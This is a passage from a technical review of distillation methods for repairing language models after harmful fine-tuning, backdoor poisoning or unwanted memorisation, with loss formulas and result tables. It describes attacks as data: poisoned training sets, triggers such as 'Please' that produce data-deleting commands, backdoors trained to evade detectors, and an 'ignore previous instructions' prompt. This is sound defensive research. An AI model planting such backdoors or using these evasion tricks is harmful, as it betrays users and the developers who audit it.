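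The researchers used the best checkpoint as the student and repeatedly chose as its teacher the checkpoint that solved most of the questions the student missed. They trained only on the student's failed attempts, and only on problems that the teacher solved more often than the student did. Average accuracy rose by 2.6 to 7.4 percentage points across three models, though the smallest model got worse on one of the seven tests. Without such filters, a weaker teacher can undo progress. In the maths experiments by Li and colleagues, a student distilled towards its own earlier version lost all its gains from RL.

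### Repairing a model after harmful fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a model unsafe, either by accident or through an attack. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who gives a customer training data that teaches a useful skill but also contains harmful answers. The customer's model becomes good at the task but also helps with dangerous requests. Going back to the original model would restore safety but lose the skill.

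The researchers attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. They trained each model on one of three tasks: writing database queries in SQL, summarising dialogues or turning English into shell commands. They added 1,500 harmful examples from BeaverTails, a publicly available safety dataset, to each task's training data. They then measured attack success on 700 other BeaverTails prompts, with a larger Qwen model as judge.

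ROPD repairs the attacked model using two teachers whose weights never change. The original model teaches safety, and the attacked model teaches the task. The student starts as a copy of the attacked model. Each training example is labelled by its source, either the task data or the harmful prompts, and the student follows the corresponding teacher for every token in the example. Nobody has to judge individual answers, but the developer must keep the two kinds of data separate.

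For each position in the text, the software finds the K tokens that the chosen teacher considers most likely and adds up the probability of all the others. With q for the teacher and p for the student, the loss is

ℓ = Σ q(v) log [ q(v) / p(v) ] + q_rest log [ q_rest / p_rest ],

where the sum covers the K chosen tokens. Suppose K is 2, the teacher gives two ways of opening a refusal probabilities of 0.80 and 0.15, and the student gives them 0.10 and 0.05. The remaining probability is 0.05 for the teacher and 0.85 for the student, so the loss is about 1.69 nats. In one of the paper's experiments, K was 50.

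The loss on task examples starts at exactly zero because the student and the task teacher are initially identical. Once training with the safety teacher begins to change the student's weights, the task teacher counteracts changes that would damage the skill.

Guo and colleagues compared ROPD with four other repairs. Rollback returns some of the changed weights towards their original values, and RESTA adds a precomputed "safety vector" to the weights. Soft-SFT fine-tunes the model on safe answers, with a weighting meant to extend safety beyond the first few tokens. SSRD corrects the model's internal activity. These are the results for Llama-2 and SQL when attack, repair and test all used the same minimal prompt format:

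| Llama-2-7B-Chat | SQL queries exactly right | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 18.6% |
| After the attack | 60.3% | 61.9% |
| ROPD | 60.7% | 20.1% |
| RESTA | 58.3% | 21.9% |
| SSRD | 58.2% | 28.4% |
| Rollback | 58.7% | 37.7% |
| Soft-SFT | 22.0% | 50.1% |

ROPD removed nearly all the harm that the attack had added and kept the skill. The repaired model still answers one harmful request in five (20.1%), because its teacher, the model before the attack, answered almost as many (18.6%). With 700 prompts, that difference is within sampling error. A developer who knows only that attack success fell from 61.9% to 20.1% might blame the repair for a weakness that the model already had before the attack.

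The original model's failure rate is a good guide to what the repair can achieve, but it isn't a strict limit. Under the same conditions, the repaired Qwen2.5 answered 26.0% of harmful requests, compared with 29.6% for the original. The gap was much larger for Gemma-2 with a prompt format designed by the attacker, where the original answered 49.9% and the repaired model 9.3%. The loss compares token probabilities on prepared text, so a student can closely match the teacher on that text and still write different complete answers.

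### Is ROPD on-policy?

Despite the method's name, the published algorithm trains the student on batches from a fixed set of examples, not on text the student writes. The loss is forward KL, with the less likely tokens grouped together. By the usual definition, this is off-policy distillation using the teacher's probabilities. Its good results are therefore evidence for the choice of teachers, not for having a teacher score what the student writes.

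Forward KL may also weaken existing skills. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL when training models for multi-step tasks. Students trained with forward KL scored below their starting point on both tests of earlier abilities, at both model sizes, while those trained with reverse KL improved in all four comparisons.

ROPD's task teacher partly protects against such losses. When Guo and colleagues left it out, the SQL score fell from 60.7% to 56.3%, while harmful answers rose only from 20.1% to 23.0%. When they instead used a task teacher trained on the SQL data without the harmful examples, the SQL score rose to 69.2% and harmful answers rose to 25.3%, but this option requires a clean copy of the task data and a second round of training.

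### Why prompt templates matter

Software usually wraps a user's request in a template of fixed text, such as markers showing who is speaking and a system prompt with general instructions. The template can greatly change a model's behaviour. The original Llama-2 answered 18.6% of harmful requests with a minimal template, but only 1.7% with its own chat template.

An attacker chooses the template for the harmful training data, and the developer who repairs the model may not know which one it was. Guo and colleagues simulated this by attacking Llama-2 in its chat template, then repairing copies in either the same template or the minimal one. They tested each copy in the template used for its repair:

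| Repair | SQL, same template | Harmful, same template | SQL, different template | Harmful, different template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROPD | 62.6% | 2.4% | 56.6% | 28.3% |
| SSRD | 58.2% | 3.1% | 48.1% | 46.3% |
| RESTA | 60.0% | 6.3% | 3.6% | 53.1% |
| Soft-SFT | 35.8% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 49.9% |
| Rollback | 58.8% | 30.9% | 41.1% | 28.9% |

The original model was already less safe with the minimal template, which explains part of the rise in harmful answers. ROPD ended about 10 points above the original model's 18.6%, and RESTA about 35 points above it.

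Guo and colleagues argue that the changes made by rollback and RESTA depend on the template in which the harmful behaviour was observed. If the attack used a different template, the change affects the wrong part of the model's behaviour and can harm the skill without removing the harmful behaviour. ROPD depends less on the template because the original model refuses most harmful requests in every template tested on Llama-2. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments do not test it separately.

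ROPD still needs the right template, because it brings the student closer to the teacher only on the text used in training. A different template changes the prefix of every token, so the correction may not carry over. A model repaired in the minimal template still answered 26.0% of harmful requests in the chat template, where the attack had taken place, even with the full 6,500 training examples. Repair in the chat template lowered this to 1.8%, about the same as the original model's rate. With that template, 1,500 examples and 15 minutes of training were enough to reach 2.4%.

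A user can also change the template after a successful repair. For the ROPD model repaired in the chat template, switching to the minimal one raised harmful answers from 2.4% to 19.7%. Guo and colleagues treat this as a weakness shared by all the repairs, whose rates in the minimal template ranged from 19.7% to 42.3%. But the original model, which was ROPD's teacher, had a rate of 18.6% in that template, so nearly all of ROPD's 19.7% comes from the teacher. Developers would need a safer teacher or additional safety training to remove these harmful answers.

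### Holding the model near the original during fine-tuning

Developers who control the fine-tuning can use the original model to prevent the fault. They add a penalty for moving away from it:

L = L_SFT + λ · KL(π_θ ‖ π₀).

Here π_θ is the model being trained, π₀ is the original, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term compares the two models' next-token probabilities on the same fine-tuning examples. RL often includes a similar penalty. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports a coefficient of 0.03 during training on human preferences, to protect other skills, and a coefficient of zero in several other stages.

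Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested the penalty by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code or on subtly bad legal, medical or security advice. Without the penalty, the fine-tuned model misbehaved on unrelated questions. With λ = 0.1, the penalty reduced this misbehaviour by 90% to 92% on all four datasets.

The penalty also made the model learn less from the training data. In the table, "broad" is the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and "narrow" is the share of misaligned answers to new questions like those used in training. The narrow behaviour is bad in these datasets, but it measures how much the model learned, which matters because a company that sells fine-tuning wants customers' data to have its intended effect.

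| λ | Code, broad | Code, narrow | Medical, broad | Medical, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.0% | 51.6% | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 52.5% | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 0.5% | 50.2% | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 25.7% | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 6.6% |

For insecure code, a weak penalty removed most of the broad misbehaviour with almost no downside, but no setting did this for medical advice. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the same contrast with an even simpler preventive method, stopping fine-tuning early and keeping that checkpoint. Early stopping usually avoided emergent misalignment while retaining more than 90% of task performance. It worked for code, but with medical advice the misalignment appeared early and could not be separated from learning the task.

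Performance also fell on harmless tasks that required very different behaviour from the original model's. Kaczér and colleagues created arithmetic problems with swapped symbols, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions. With λ = 0.1, the model scored between 0% and 1%, no better than before training.

A simplified calculation shows why unfamiliar answers are the hardest to learn. Suppose the training data always gives one particular token as correct. If the original model gave that token a probability of 0.1, the loss with λ = 0.1 is lowest when the new probability is above 0.999. If the original model gave it a probability of one in a million, the loss is lowest at about 0.69. The new model would then get an answer that needs ten such tokens in a row right about 2% of the time.

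The penalty did not hurt performance on a test of questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, where the model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. The answers were passages copied from a text in the prompt, so the original model may have given the right words a reasonable probability despite being weak in Faroese. In RL on school mathematics, a smaller model improved from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with a coefficient of 0.1. With a coefficient of 1.0, it scored 61.3%, which was lower than before training.

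Mixing in a small amount of good data interfered less with learning. Kaczér and colleagues selected answers to which an aligned model assigned a much higher probability than misaligned models did, left out refusals and added these examples to the fine-tuning data. Adding 5% reduced broad misbehaviour by about 94% on average and left the narrow learning intact. However, 10.6% of the medical model's answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with 0.5% under the KL penalty. The better choice therefore depends on how far the new task departs from what the original model would do.

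A more selective penalty could reduce the conflict. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) compares the model's internal features with those of the frozen original and penalises only increases in features linked to emergent misalignment. The rest of the model can change freely, but the misalignment can return if training continues for long enough.

### What the earlier version has to be like

An earlier version of the model is a suitable teacher only if the fault appeared after that checkpoint. Developers can check this by giving the old version the prompts that reveal the fault, in each template that users might choose. If the old version also shows the fault, distillation will tend to preserve it, as it did with Llama-2 in the minimal template. A later checkpoint is more likely to share the fault, but an earlier one lacks more of the skills the model has learned since.

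Developers also need access to the old model's weights, or at least to its token probabilities. A customer who fine-tunes a model through an online service may have neither. They can instead train on a small set of good answers, which was enough to reverse emergent misalignment in GPT-4o.

If developers plan to repeat the repair after each new round of fine-tuning, they should keep using the same clean version as the teacher rather than switch to the latest repaired model. The repaired model has more of the new skills, but *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a model's safety can decline when it learns repeatedly from its own updated versions, even if the training data is harmless.

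## Removing planted triggers and unwanted knowledge

Developers cannot use an earlier version of a model as the teacher if they never had one or if it has the same fault. Someone who downloads a model with a backdoor usually has only the poisoned weights. Private or dangerous knowledge often comes from pre-training, so every capable version of the model has it. In both cases, developers have to build a teacher from the faulty model or from a much weaker one.

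### Teaching a model to ignore its trigger

A backdoored model behaves normally when the trigger is absent, so it can demonstrate the right behaviour. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) defines removal on this basis. If τ(x) is the prompt x with the trigger inserted, θ the poisoned weights and θ′ the repaired ones, the goal is

p_θ′(· | τ(x)) ≈ p_θ(· | x).

In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Wang, Lin and colleagues use the right-hand side as a teacher. Their method, UNMASK, is for masked diffusion language models, which do not write from left to right. Such a model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks, called masks, predicts all of them at once and fills in some at each step. In one poisoned model, adding "Please" to a coding request could produce a command that deletes sensitive data.

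The teacher is a frozen copy of the poisoned model, and it receives only the clean prompt. The student starts with the same weights and receives the prompt both with and without the trigger. Training minimises

L = Σⱼ KL( π₀(j | x) ‖ π_θ(j | τ(x)) ) + β Σⱼ KL( π₀(j | x) ‖ π_θ(j | x) ),

where π₀ is the teacher, π_θ the student, and j a position in the answer while all of it is still masked. The first term trains the student to respond to the triggered prompt as the teacher responds to the clean one. The second starts at zero and grows if the student's behaviour on clean prompts drifts. The team gave the terms equal weight (β = 1) and trained for 600 steps on 512 ordinary prompts, with no written answers.

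This loss requires the trigger, which UNMASK finds by giving each token in a prompt two scores. To measure a token's influence, the software masks it and calculates how much the predicted answer changes, in KL divergence, at the five most affected positions. To measure its independence, the software compares the model's probability for the token given the rest of the prompt, c, with its probability when the whole prompt is masked, m:

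independence = m / (m + c).

An ordinary word fits its context, so its independence is low. If m is 0.001 and c is 0.2, its independence is about 0.005. For a trigger dropped into an unrelated sentence, c might be 0.0001, which gives an independence of 0.91 with the same m. The software multiplies each word's two scores and flags the prompt if any product exceeds a threshold set on clean prompts. Both scores are necessary because the subject of a question also strongly influences the answer, and a rare name may fit its context poorly without being a trigger.

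Across 40 poisoned models, UNMASK detected 99.3% of triggered prompts while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. The best of seven detectors adapted from other kinds of model detected 54.8%. The next table shows the results of the retraining that followed. For a backdoor, attack success is the share of triggered prompts that produce the attacker's chosen behaviour. A judge model rated answers to clean prompts from 1 to 5.

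| Backdoor and model | Attack success before | After | Answer quality before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code, LLaDA-8B | 100% | 0% | 2.84 | 2.76 |
| Safety bypass, LLaDA-8B | 89% | 5% | 3.88 | 4.14 |
| Safety bypass, Dream-7B | 87% | 4% | 3.46 | 3.39 |
| Inserted content, Dream-7B | 92% | 1% | 3.76 | 3.38 |
| Mean of all 12 groups | 95% | 1% | 3.57 | 3.56 |

The team also tested an attacker who trains the backdoor to have little effect on the first predictions, which should hide it from the influence score. This training lowered the attack's success rate from 82% to 6%. A more serious limitation is that UNMASK looks for triggers only in the prompts it receives, so it cannot find a trigger that nobody has used yet.

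*TMT* (2026) applies the same kind of self-teaching to models that control robots from camera images. The poisoned model chooses actions from a clean view, and the researchers carry out those actions in a clean environment and in one containing the trigger. The student then learns to choose those actions in both environments.

### When the trigger is unknown

Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data often leaves a backdoor in place, and safety training can too, but fine-tuning may weaken the backdoor enough to produce a useful teacher. Li, Lyu and colleagues showed this with image classifiers in *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021). They fine-tuned a copy of the poisoned network on 5% of the clean training data and used it as the teacher. The student was the original poisoned network, trained on the same images and their correct labels.

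The student was also trained to match the teacher's attention maps, which show where in an image a network is most active. For each location, the software squares the activity of every channel in a layer and sums the squares. It scales the maps to the same overall magnitude, then penalises the distance between the teacher's map and the student's. Across six kinds of attack, average success fell from 99.0% to 7.2%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 83.5% to 80.8%. Fine-tuning alone left attack success at 37.4%. Since the teacher came from the same kind of fine-tuning, the student probably had a weaker backdoor than its teacher.

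A clean teacher can also be much smaller than the student. In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* (2024), Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They then used it to repair poisoned versions of Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen2.5. When the trigger was the letters "mn", attack success on Llama 3 fell from 99.8% to 2.2%, while accuracy barely changed.

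They also tested which part of the teacher's signal mattered, using the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" as the trigger:

| Training on clean reviews | Llama 3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels only | 99.9% | 90.2% | 83.1% |
| Labels and teacher's output probabilities | 84.3% | 91.2% | 68.5% |
| Labels and teacher's internal activity | 5.4% | 5.8% | 32.6% |
| All three | 9.1% | 10.9% | 10.9% |

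Matching the teacher's outputs did little because the training reviews contained no triggers, and a poisoned model already classifies clean reviews correctly. Matching outputs was enough in UNMASK because the student received triggered prompts. Matching internal activity can change how the student processes even the reviews it gets right, which apparently disrupts the backdoor.

The small teacher worked less well on the task of sorting news articles into four topics. The success rate of attacks on Vicuna that used sentence structure as a trigger fell only from 95.2% to 46.8%. A classifier can also guide the student only on the task it has learned, so this approach suits a single-task model better than a general assistant.

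Developers who have the poisoned training data can repair it instead. In *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the poisoned model answers the training questions again with selected parts of each image masked, which usually prevents the trigger from working. These answers replace the poisoned ones, and the model trains on the cleaned data. If about 75% of the image is masked, however, the model may decline to answer because it lacks information.

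### Pushing the student away from a poisoned teacher

*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses the poisoned model as an example of what the student should avoid, whereas the methods so far give the student something to copy. A detector first flags inputs that produce unusual internal activity. It measures how far the activity is from its typical values on clean inputs, and whether the changes from layer to layer mostly follow a single direction. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, the detector missed an average of 10% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 7% of clean ones.

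The student starts as a copy of the poisoned model, and training minimises

L = −λ₁ · KL( student(x′) ‖ teacher(x′) ) + λ₂ · (error on correctly labelled clean inputs),

where x′ is a flagged input. The minus sign rewards the student for disagreeing with the teacher. Hu and colleagues compared DUP with three earlier defences: ONION, which deletes out-of-place words from the input, one abbreviated TG, and BadActs, which they tested only on BERT. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B on SST-2:

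| Trigger | Attack success, ONION | Attack success, TG | Attack success, DUP | Accuracy, TG | Accuracy, DUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 23.3% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 89.1% | 92.0% |
| Fixed sentence | 84.0% | 17.8% | 0.0% | 93.0% | 90.1% |
| Biblical style | 99.9% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 93.2% | 90.6% |
| Sentence structure | 98.7% | 55.9% | 0.7% | 93.0% | 90.2% |

DUP stopped nearly all the attacks, but its accuracy was two to three points lower than TG's on three of the four triggers. The task made the attacks easier to remove because SST-2 has only two labels, so moving away from the attacker's label means moving towards the correct one. The KL term is highest when the student gives all its probability to the option to which the teacher gives the lowest probability, so a language model choosing among tens of thousands of tokens could increase the term by writing nonsense.

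The model therefore depends on the clean examples to stay useful. When Hu and colleagues removed the clean-example term from the loss, attack success on BERT fell to zero, but the model's accuracy collapsed. When they removed the KL term instead, accuracy stayed high and the backdoor remained.

### A teacher that has learned nothing

Unwanted knowledge has no trigger to remove, so developers need another way to find out how the model would respond without that knowledge. The ideal teacher is a model trained from scratch on everything except the unwanted data, but training one is usually too expensive. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, instead used an untrained network with random weights, which they called the incompetent teacher. They paired it with a competent teacher, the original network.

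With u = 1 for data to forget and u = 0 for data to keep, the loss on an input x is

L = (1 − u) · KL( competent(x) ‖ student(x) ) + u · KL( incompetent(x) ‖ student(x) ).

The student starts as a copy of the original network. It is trained to match a random network's probabilities on the data to forget, and the original network's behaviour on a sample of the remaining data. The random network's probabilities contain no information about the images.

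In one experiment, a network sorted images into 20 broad categories, and the researchers made it forget one kind of image within a category:

| Images to forget | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Network never trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets | 82% | 2% | 3% |
| Lamps | 77% | 5% | 14% |
| Babies | 93% | 77% | 82% |
| Sea | 97% | 84% | 83% |

Accuracy on other images fell by about one percentage point or less. A network that has seen other people can usually classify a baby as a person, so the 77% for babies does not mean that forgetting failed, and the last column is a better standard than zero accuracy.

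By another measure, the student differed from a network that had never been trained on rockets. An attack that estimates whether an image was in the training data gave rockets a probability of 0.98 on the original network, 0.52 on a network never trained on them and 0.00 on the student. *RULER* (2026) found a similar trace in networks trained on tabular data. A version of the method passed tests based on outputs, but when 1% of the data was to be forgotten, it moved those records further from the others inside the network than four alternatives did. The knowledge may also be recoverable, since *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) restored accuracy on forgotten image classes to between 70% and 98% in a relearning test.

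### Lowering the score of a memorised token

A random teacher is a poor fit for language models because it would give nearly equal probability to every token, and a student that copied it would write gibberish. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, instead change only one part of the original model's prediction. They start with its logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. At each position in a memorised passage, they subtract a number γ from the logit of the token to forget, then convert the scores back into probabilities. If that token is m, the target is

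q(v) ∝ π₀(v) · exp(−γ) for v = m, and q(v) ∝ π₀(v) for every other token.

Suppose a model has memorised someone's address and is about to write the street name:

| Next token | Original | Target, γ = 3 | Target, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maple (memorised) | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.0004 |
| Oak | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| High | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

With γ = 3, the software multiplies 0.90 by e⁻³, or about 0.050, which gives 0.045. The three values then add up to 0.145, and dividing each by that total gives the target. "Oak" remains 1.5 times as likely as "High", so the target preserves the model's relative probabilities for the other words. The student learns this fixed target by minimising KL divergence.

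Gradient ascent, the simplest alternative, lowers the probability of the memorised token without specifying what should replace it. If the student gives that token probability s, gradient ascent pushes the token's score down with strength 1 − s, which grows from 0.10 when s is 0.90 to 0.99 when s is 0.01. The push is therefore strongest after the model has stopped giving the unwanted answer, and the continuing changes damage the rest of the model. With a fixed target probability t, the push is s − t. If t is 0.31, the push falls from 0.59 when s is 0.90 to zero when the student matches the target.

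Dong and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-Neo 125M, using passages that GPT-Neo models are known to have memorised. The extraction score measures how often the model's output repeats three-token sequences from these passages. MAUVE measures how closely the model's ordinary writing resembles human text, up to a maximum of 1. Like gradient ascent, negative preference optimization (NPO) pushes the model away from the unwanted text, but more slowly.

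| Method | Extraction score | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.202 | 0.718 |
| Gradient ascent, moderate | 0.092 | 0.119 |
| Gradient ascent, strong | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| NPO, mild | 0.114 | 0.685 |
| NPO, stronger | 0.038 | 0.026 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 30 | 0.013 | 0.437 |

Mild NPO worked as well as mild UNDIAL, so a method without a fixed target can succeed if it stops in time. When the researchers pushed for more forgetting, NPO's writing became unusable, while UNDIAL's got noticeably worse but remained usable. UNDIAL was also more stable when they used it to make Llama-2-7B forget several sets of BBC News articles one after another.

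However, UNDIAL's target can contain false information. In the example, the student learns to answer "Oak" or "High Street" instead of "I don't know". A wrong address may protect someone's privacy, but invented answers would be a serious problem in a model that people consult for facts.

### A teacher told to withhold the subject

*DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) aims to make the student refuse clearly. As in context distillation, only the teacher sees an instruction, which tells it to act as if it had never known about a subject, such as the Harry Potter books.

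The student learns from the teacher's scores for the token that begins the answer. DUET selects the 1,000 tokens with the highest teacher logits and minimises

L = Σₖ h( g_student(k | x) − g_teacher(k | c, x) ),

where g is a logit, x the question, c the instruction and h a penalty that limits the effect of unusually large differences. Before training, the highest-scoring tokens began Harry Potter answers. Afterwards, they included "None" and "Unfortunately". The same loss applies to general questions, where the instruction should make little difference, so these questions help to preserve the student's other knowledge.

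Zhong and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 100 Harry Potter questions and 100 general ones, about 2,200 tokens in all. The full text of the books is about 1.44 million tokens. The first two columns below show how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones, so a lower score is better for Harry Potter.

| Method | Harry Potter, 500 questions | General questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
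| Original model | 40.0 | 84.3 | 61.5% |
| Original model with instruction | 4.5 | 80.1 | 61.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.9% |
| NPO | 26.8 | 69.7 | 54.8% |
| FLAT | 0.6 | 58.3 | 58.9% |
| SFT on written refusals | 37.8 | 75.3 | 60.5% |
| DUET | 6.0 | 78.3 | 61.5% |

FLAT, which trains on both unwanted answers and refusals, removed more of the unwanted knowledge than DUET but did much worse on general questions. DUET came close to its teacher on every measure. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, DUET lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 29.4%, near the 25% expected from guessing, while its MMLU score rose from 58.1% to 60.6%. RMU, a method that disrupts the model's internal activity on the unwanted subject, lowered biology accuracy to 31.9%, with an MMLU score of 57.2%.

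The team then added a prompt telling the model to ignore previous instructions. The instructed teacher's Harry Potter score rose from 4.5 to 37.6, but DUET's rose only from 6.0 to 7.3. This confirms that the student no longer needs the instruction, but it is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the student's prompt contained no instruction to override.

A test that asked the model to continue passages was harder. DUET lowered the Harry Potter score from 26.5 to 7.1, but the score on general passages also fell, from 65.8 to 55.3. Training on statements instead of questions gave a Harry Potter score of 1.6 and a general score of 67.2, so the training examples should resemble the ways people might ask for the knowledge.

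An instruction alone can be too weak for models that also process images. In *Visual-Noise Guided In-Context Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026), Chen, He and colleagues tried to make LLaVA-1.5-7B withhold private facts about people in pictures. The strictest instruction lowered the overlap with the private answers only from 0.571 to 0.458. Combining the instruction with a disturbed picture lowered it to 0.109, so they used this combination as the teacher. The student, which received the original picture and no instruction, reached 0.200, while its score on data it was meant to remember fell by only 0.055.

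### What developers have to specify

The methods require different information before training, and this often decides which of them a developer can use:

| Method | Information needed | What the student moves towards |
|---|---|---|
| UNMASK | The trigger, or a prompt containing it | The poisoned model's response without the trigger |
| Neural attention distillation | Labelled clean data | Internal activity of a fine-tuned copy |
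| Small clean teacher | Labelled clean data and a clean small model | The small model's outputs and internal activity |
| DUP | Suspect inputs and labelled clean data | Correct labels, and away from the poisoned model |
| Incompetent teacher | The data to forget and some to keep | Random predictions on the data to forget |
| UNDIAL | The exact text to forget | The original prediction with one logit lowered |
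| DUET | The subject and questions about it | The instructed model's highest logits |

DUET needs the least data about the unwanted knowledge, since it requires neither the original text nor the answers, but its results depend heavily on the instruction given to the teacher. When Zhong and colleagues used a short instruction not to answer questions about Harry Potter, the student's Harry Potter score was 10.1 (lower is better) and its score on general questions was 82.0. When they told the teacher to refuse every question, the scores were much worse, at 25.6 and 50.5.

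The subject to be removed also needs a clear boundary. Harry Potter is fairly easy to separate from other topics, but hazardous biology overlaps with ordinary medicine. Zhong and colleagues expect methods to do worst on questions near such a boundary, and suggest specifying the boundary in the teacher's instruction.

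## Why copying a clean model's outputs can leave the old ability in place

DUET, UNDIAL and the incompetent teacher method train a student until it answers like a model without the unwanted knowledge. But very different weights can produce the same answers, and some of those weights may still hold most of what the model learned. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with an ideal teacher that had never learned the unwanted material.

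### One clean teacher, two students

The team trained every model from scratch to be sure that the teacher was clean. In the language experiment, they trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and Korean was the ability they wanted to remove. The teacher had the same design but was trained only on the English. Researchers call such a model an oracle because it shows how the faulty model would behave if it had never been trained on the unwanted data. In the arithmetic experiment, a 300-million-parameter model learned all four operations, while its oracle learned only addition and subtraction.

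Two students then copied each oracle. One started from the weights of the model that had both abilities, and the other from random weights. Training lowered the forward KL between student and oracle on a mixture of wanted and unwanted text, so the first student was also trained to predict Korean as badly as a model never trained on it. The KL fell almost to zero for both students.

Lee and colleagues then tested relearning by training each student and the oracle on the unwanted material for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic. They repeated this at ten learning rates and, at each stage, used the result from the rate that had brought back the most of the unwanted ability. The student that had once known Korean recovered it quickly. The student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle, which had to learn it from scratch.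 The results were the same for arithmetic and at every learning rate.

The two students had the same teacher and ended with nearly the same outputs, so the difference came from their starting weights. The teacher was already perfect, so a better one could not have helped.

According to one of the researchers, even the arithmetic oracle reached 50% performance on the forgotten operations under this attack, so a corrected model that reaches the same level may have retained none of the old ability.

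### How two networks can agree and still differ

A network with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Suppose its output is a · b, and an output of 1 means that the unwanted ability is present. The faulty network has a = 2 and b = 0.5. Gradient descent trains it to output 0, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so b changes much more than a. Training ends with b at 0 and a still at about 1.9, because the gradient is zero once the output is correct.

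A new network with a = 0.1 and b = 0 also outputs 0, so no test of outputs can distinguish it from the old one. But if someone then trains both networks to output 1, the old one passes 0.5 after 2 steps and the new one after 31.

Bruce Lee, the paper's lead author, gives a similar account of large networks in a later personal post, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*. Training builds weights that are useful for prediction, each of which supports many behaviours. Fine-tuning can stop one behaviour without dismantling those weights, and a little more training reconnects it. Lee says he has no formal argument for this, but the oracle experiment is hard to explain otherwise.

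### Copying a suppressed model into new weights

Developers rarely have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with a model whose unwanted ability they had only suppressed. Their method, Unlearn-and-Distill, has two steps:

1. Use an ordinary unlearning method to stop the original model from showing the ability.
2. Train a randomly initialised network of the same design to match the suppressed model's next-token probabilities on the original pre-training text.

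For the first step, they tried RMU and two other methods, GradDiff and MaxEnt. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the unwanted text with ordinary training on the rest, and MaxEnt pushes predictions on the unwanted text towards equal probability for every token. MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38 nats per token, close to the loss from guessing evenly among all tokens, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.

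The text for the second step still includes all the Korean, but the student learns from the teacher's predictions about it rather than the text itself. Those predictions are almost uniform, so the student learns very little Korean from them. With all three methods, the new students relearned more slowly than the suppressed models they had copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

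The suppression step needs much less labelling than filtering, which requires a decision about every document. Lee and colleagues labelled less than 0.01% of the pre-training data for this step.

The method depends on how well the first step works. In the arithmetic experiment, the original model solved 87.5% of addition and subtraction problems and 86.8% of the others. After MaxEnt, it solved 79.5% of addition and subtraction problems and 1.3% of the others. After RMU, it solved 61.5% and 6.8%, and the student that copied the RMU model was less resistant to relearning than the one that copied the MaxEnt model.

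A teacher can also pass on an ability that it no longer shows. *Distillation robustifies unlearning*, the team's 2025 post about the paper, describes suppressing a small model's ability to tell stories involving trees. A student distilled from that model was still vulnerable to relearning, although filtering the data would have prevented this. In the discussion, one of the researchers gives an example of how information can leak. A company has data centres in two cities, and developers want the student to learn about only one of them. When the teacher reads a harmless sentence about that one, it may still give a high probability to the other city's name, and the student learns both. Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise a 3 from images of other digits in much the same way.

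Leaks can also happen when the student writes the text. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) uses a teacher instructed to treat the answer as unknown. If the student has already written part of the forgotten answer, that teacher tends to complete it. The method therefore masks the forgotten tokens in the teacher's predictions before the student learns from them.

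### Damaging only part of the network

Starting from random weights costs about as much as training a new model. UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, saves some of that cost by damaging the suppressed model instead of discarding it. Its three steps are to suppress the ability, damage the weights, and distil the suppressed model into the damaged copy until the useful skills return. The damage follows the formula

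θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN,

where N is a random number of the kind used to initialise a new network. The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old weight is lost, and β controls the size of the noise.

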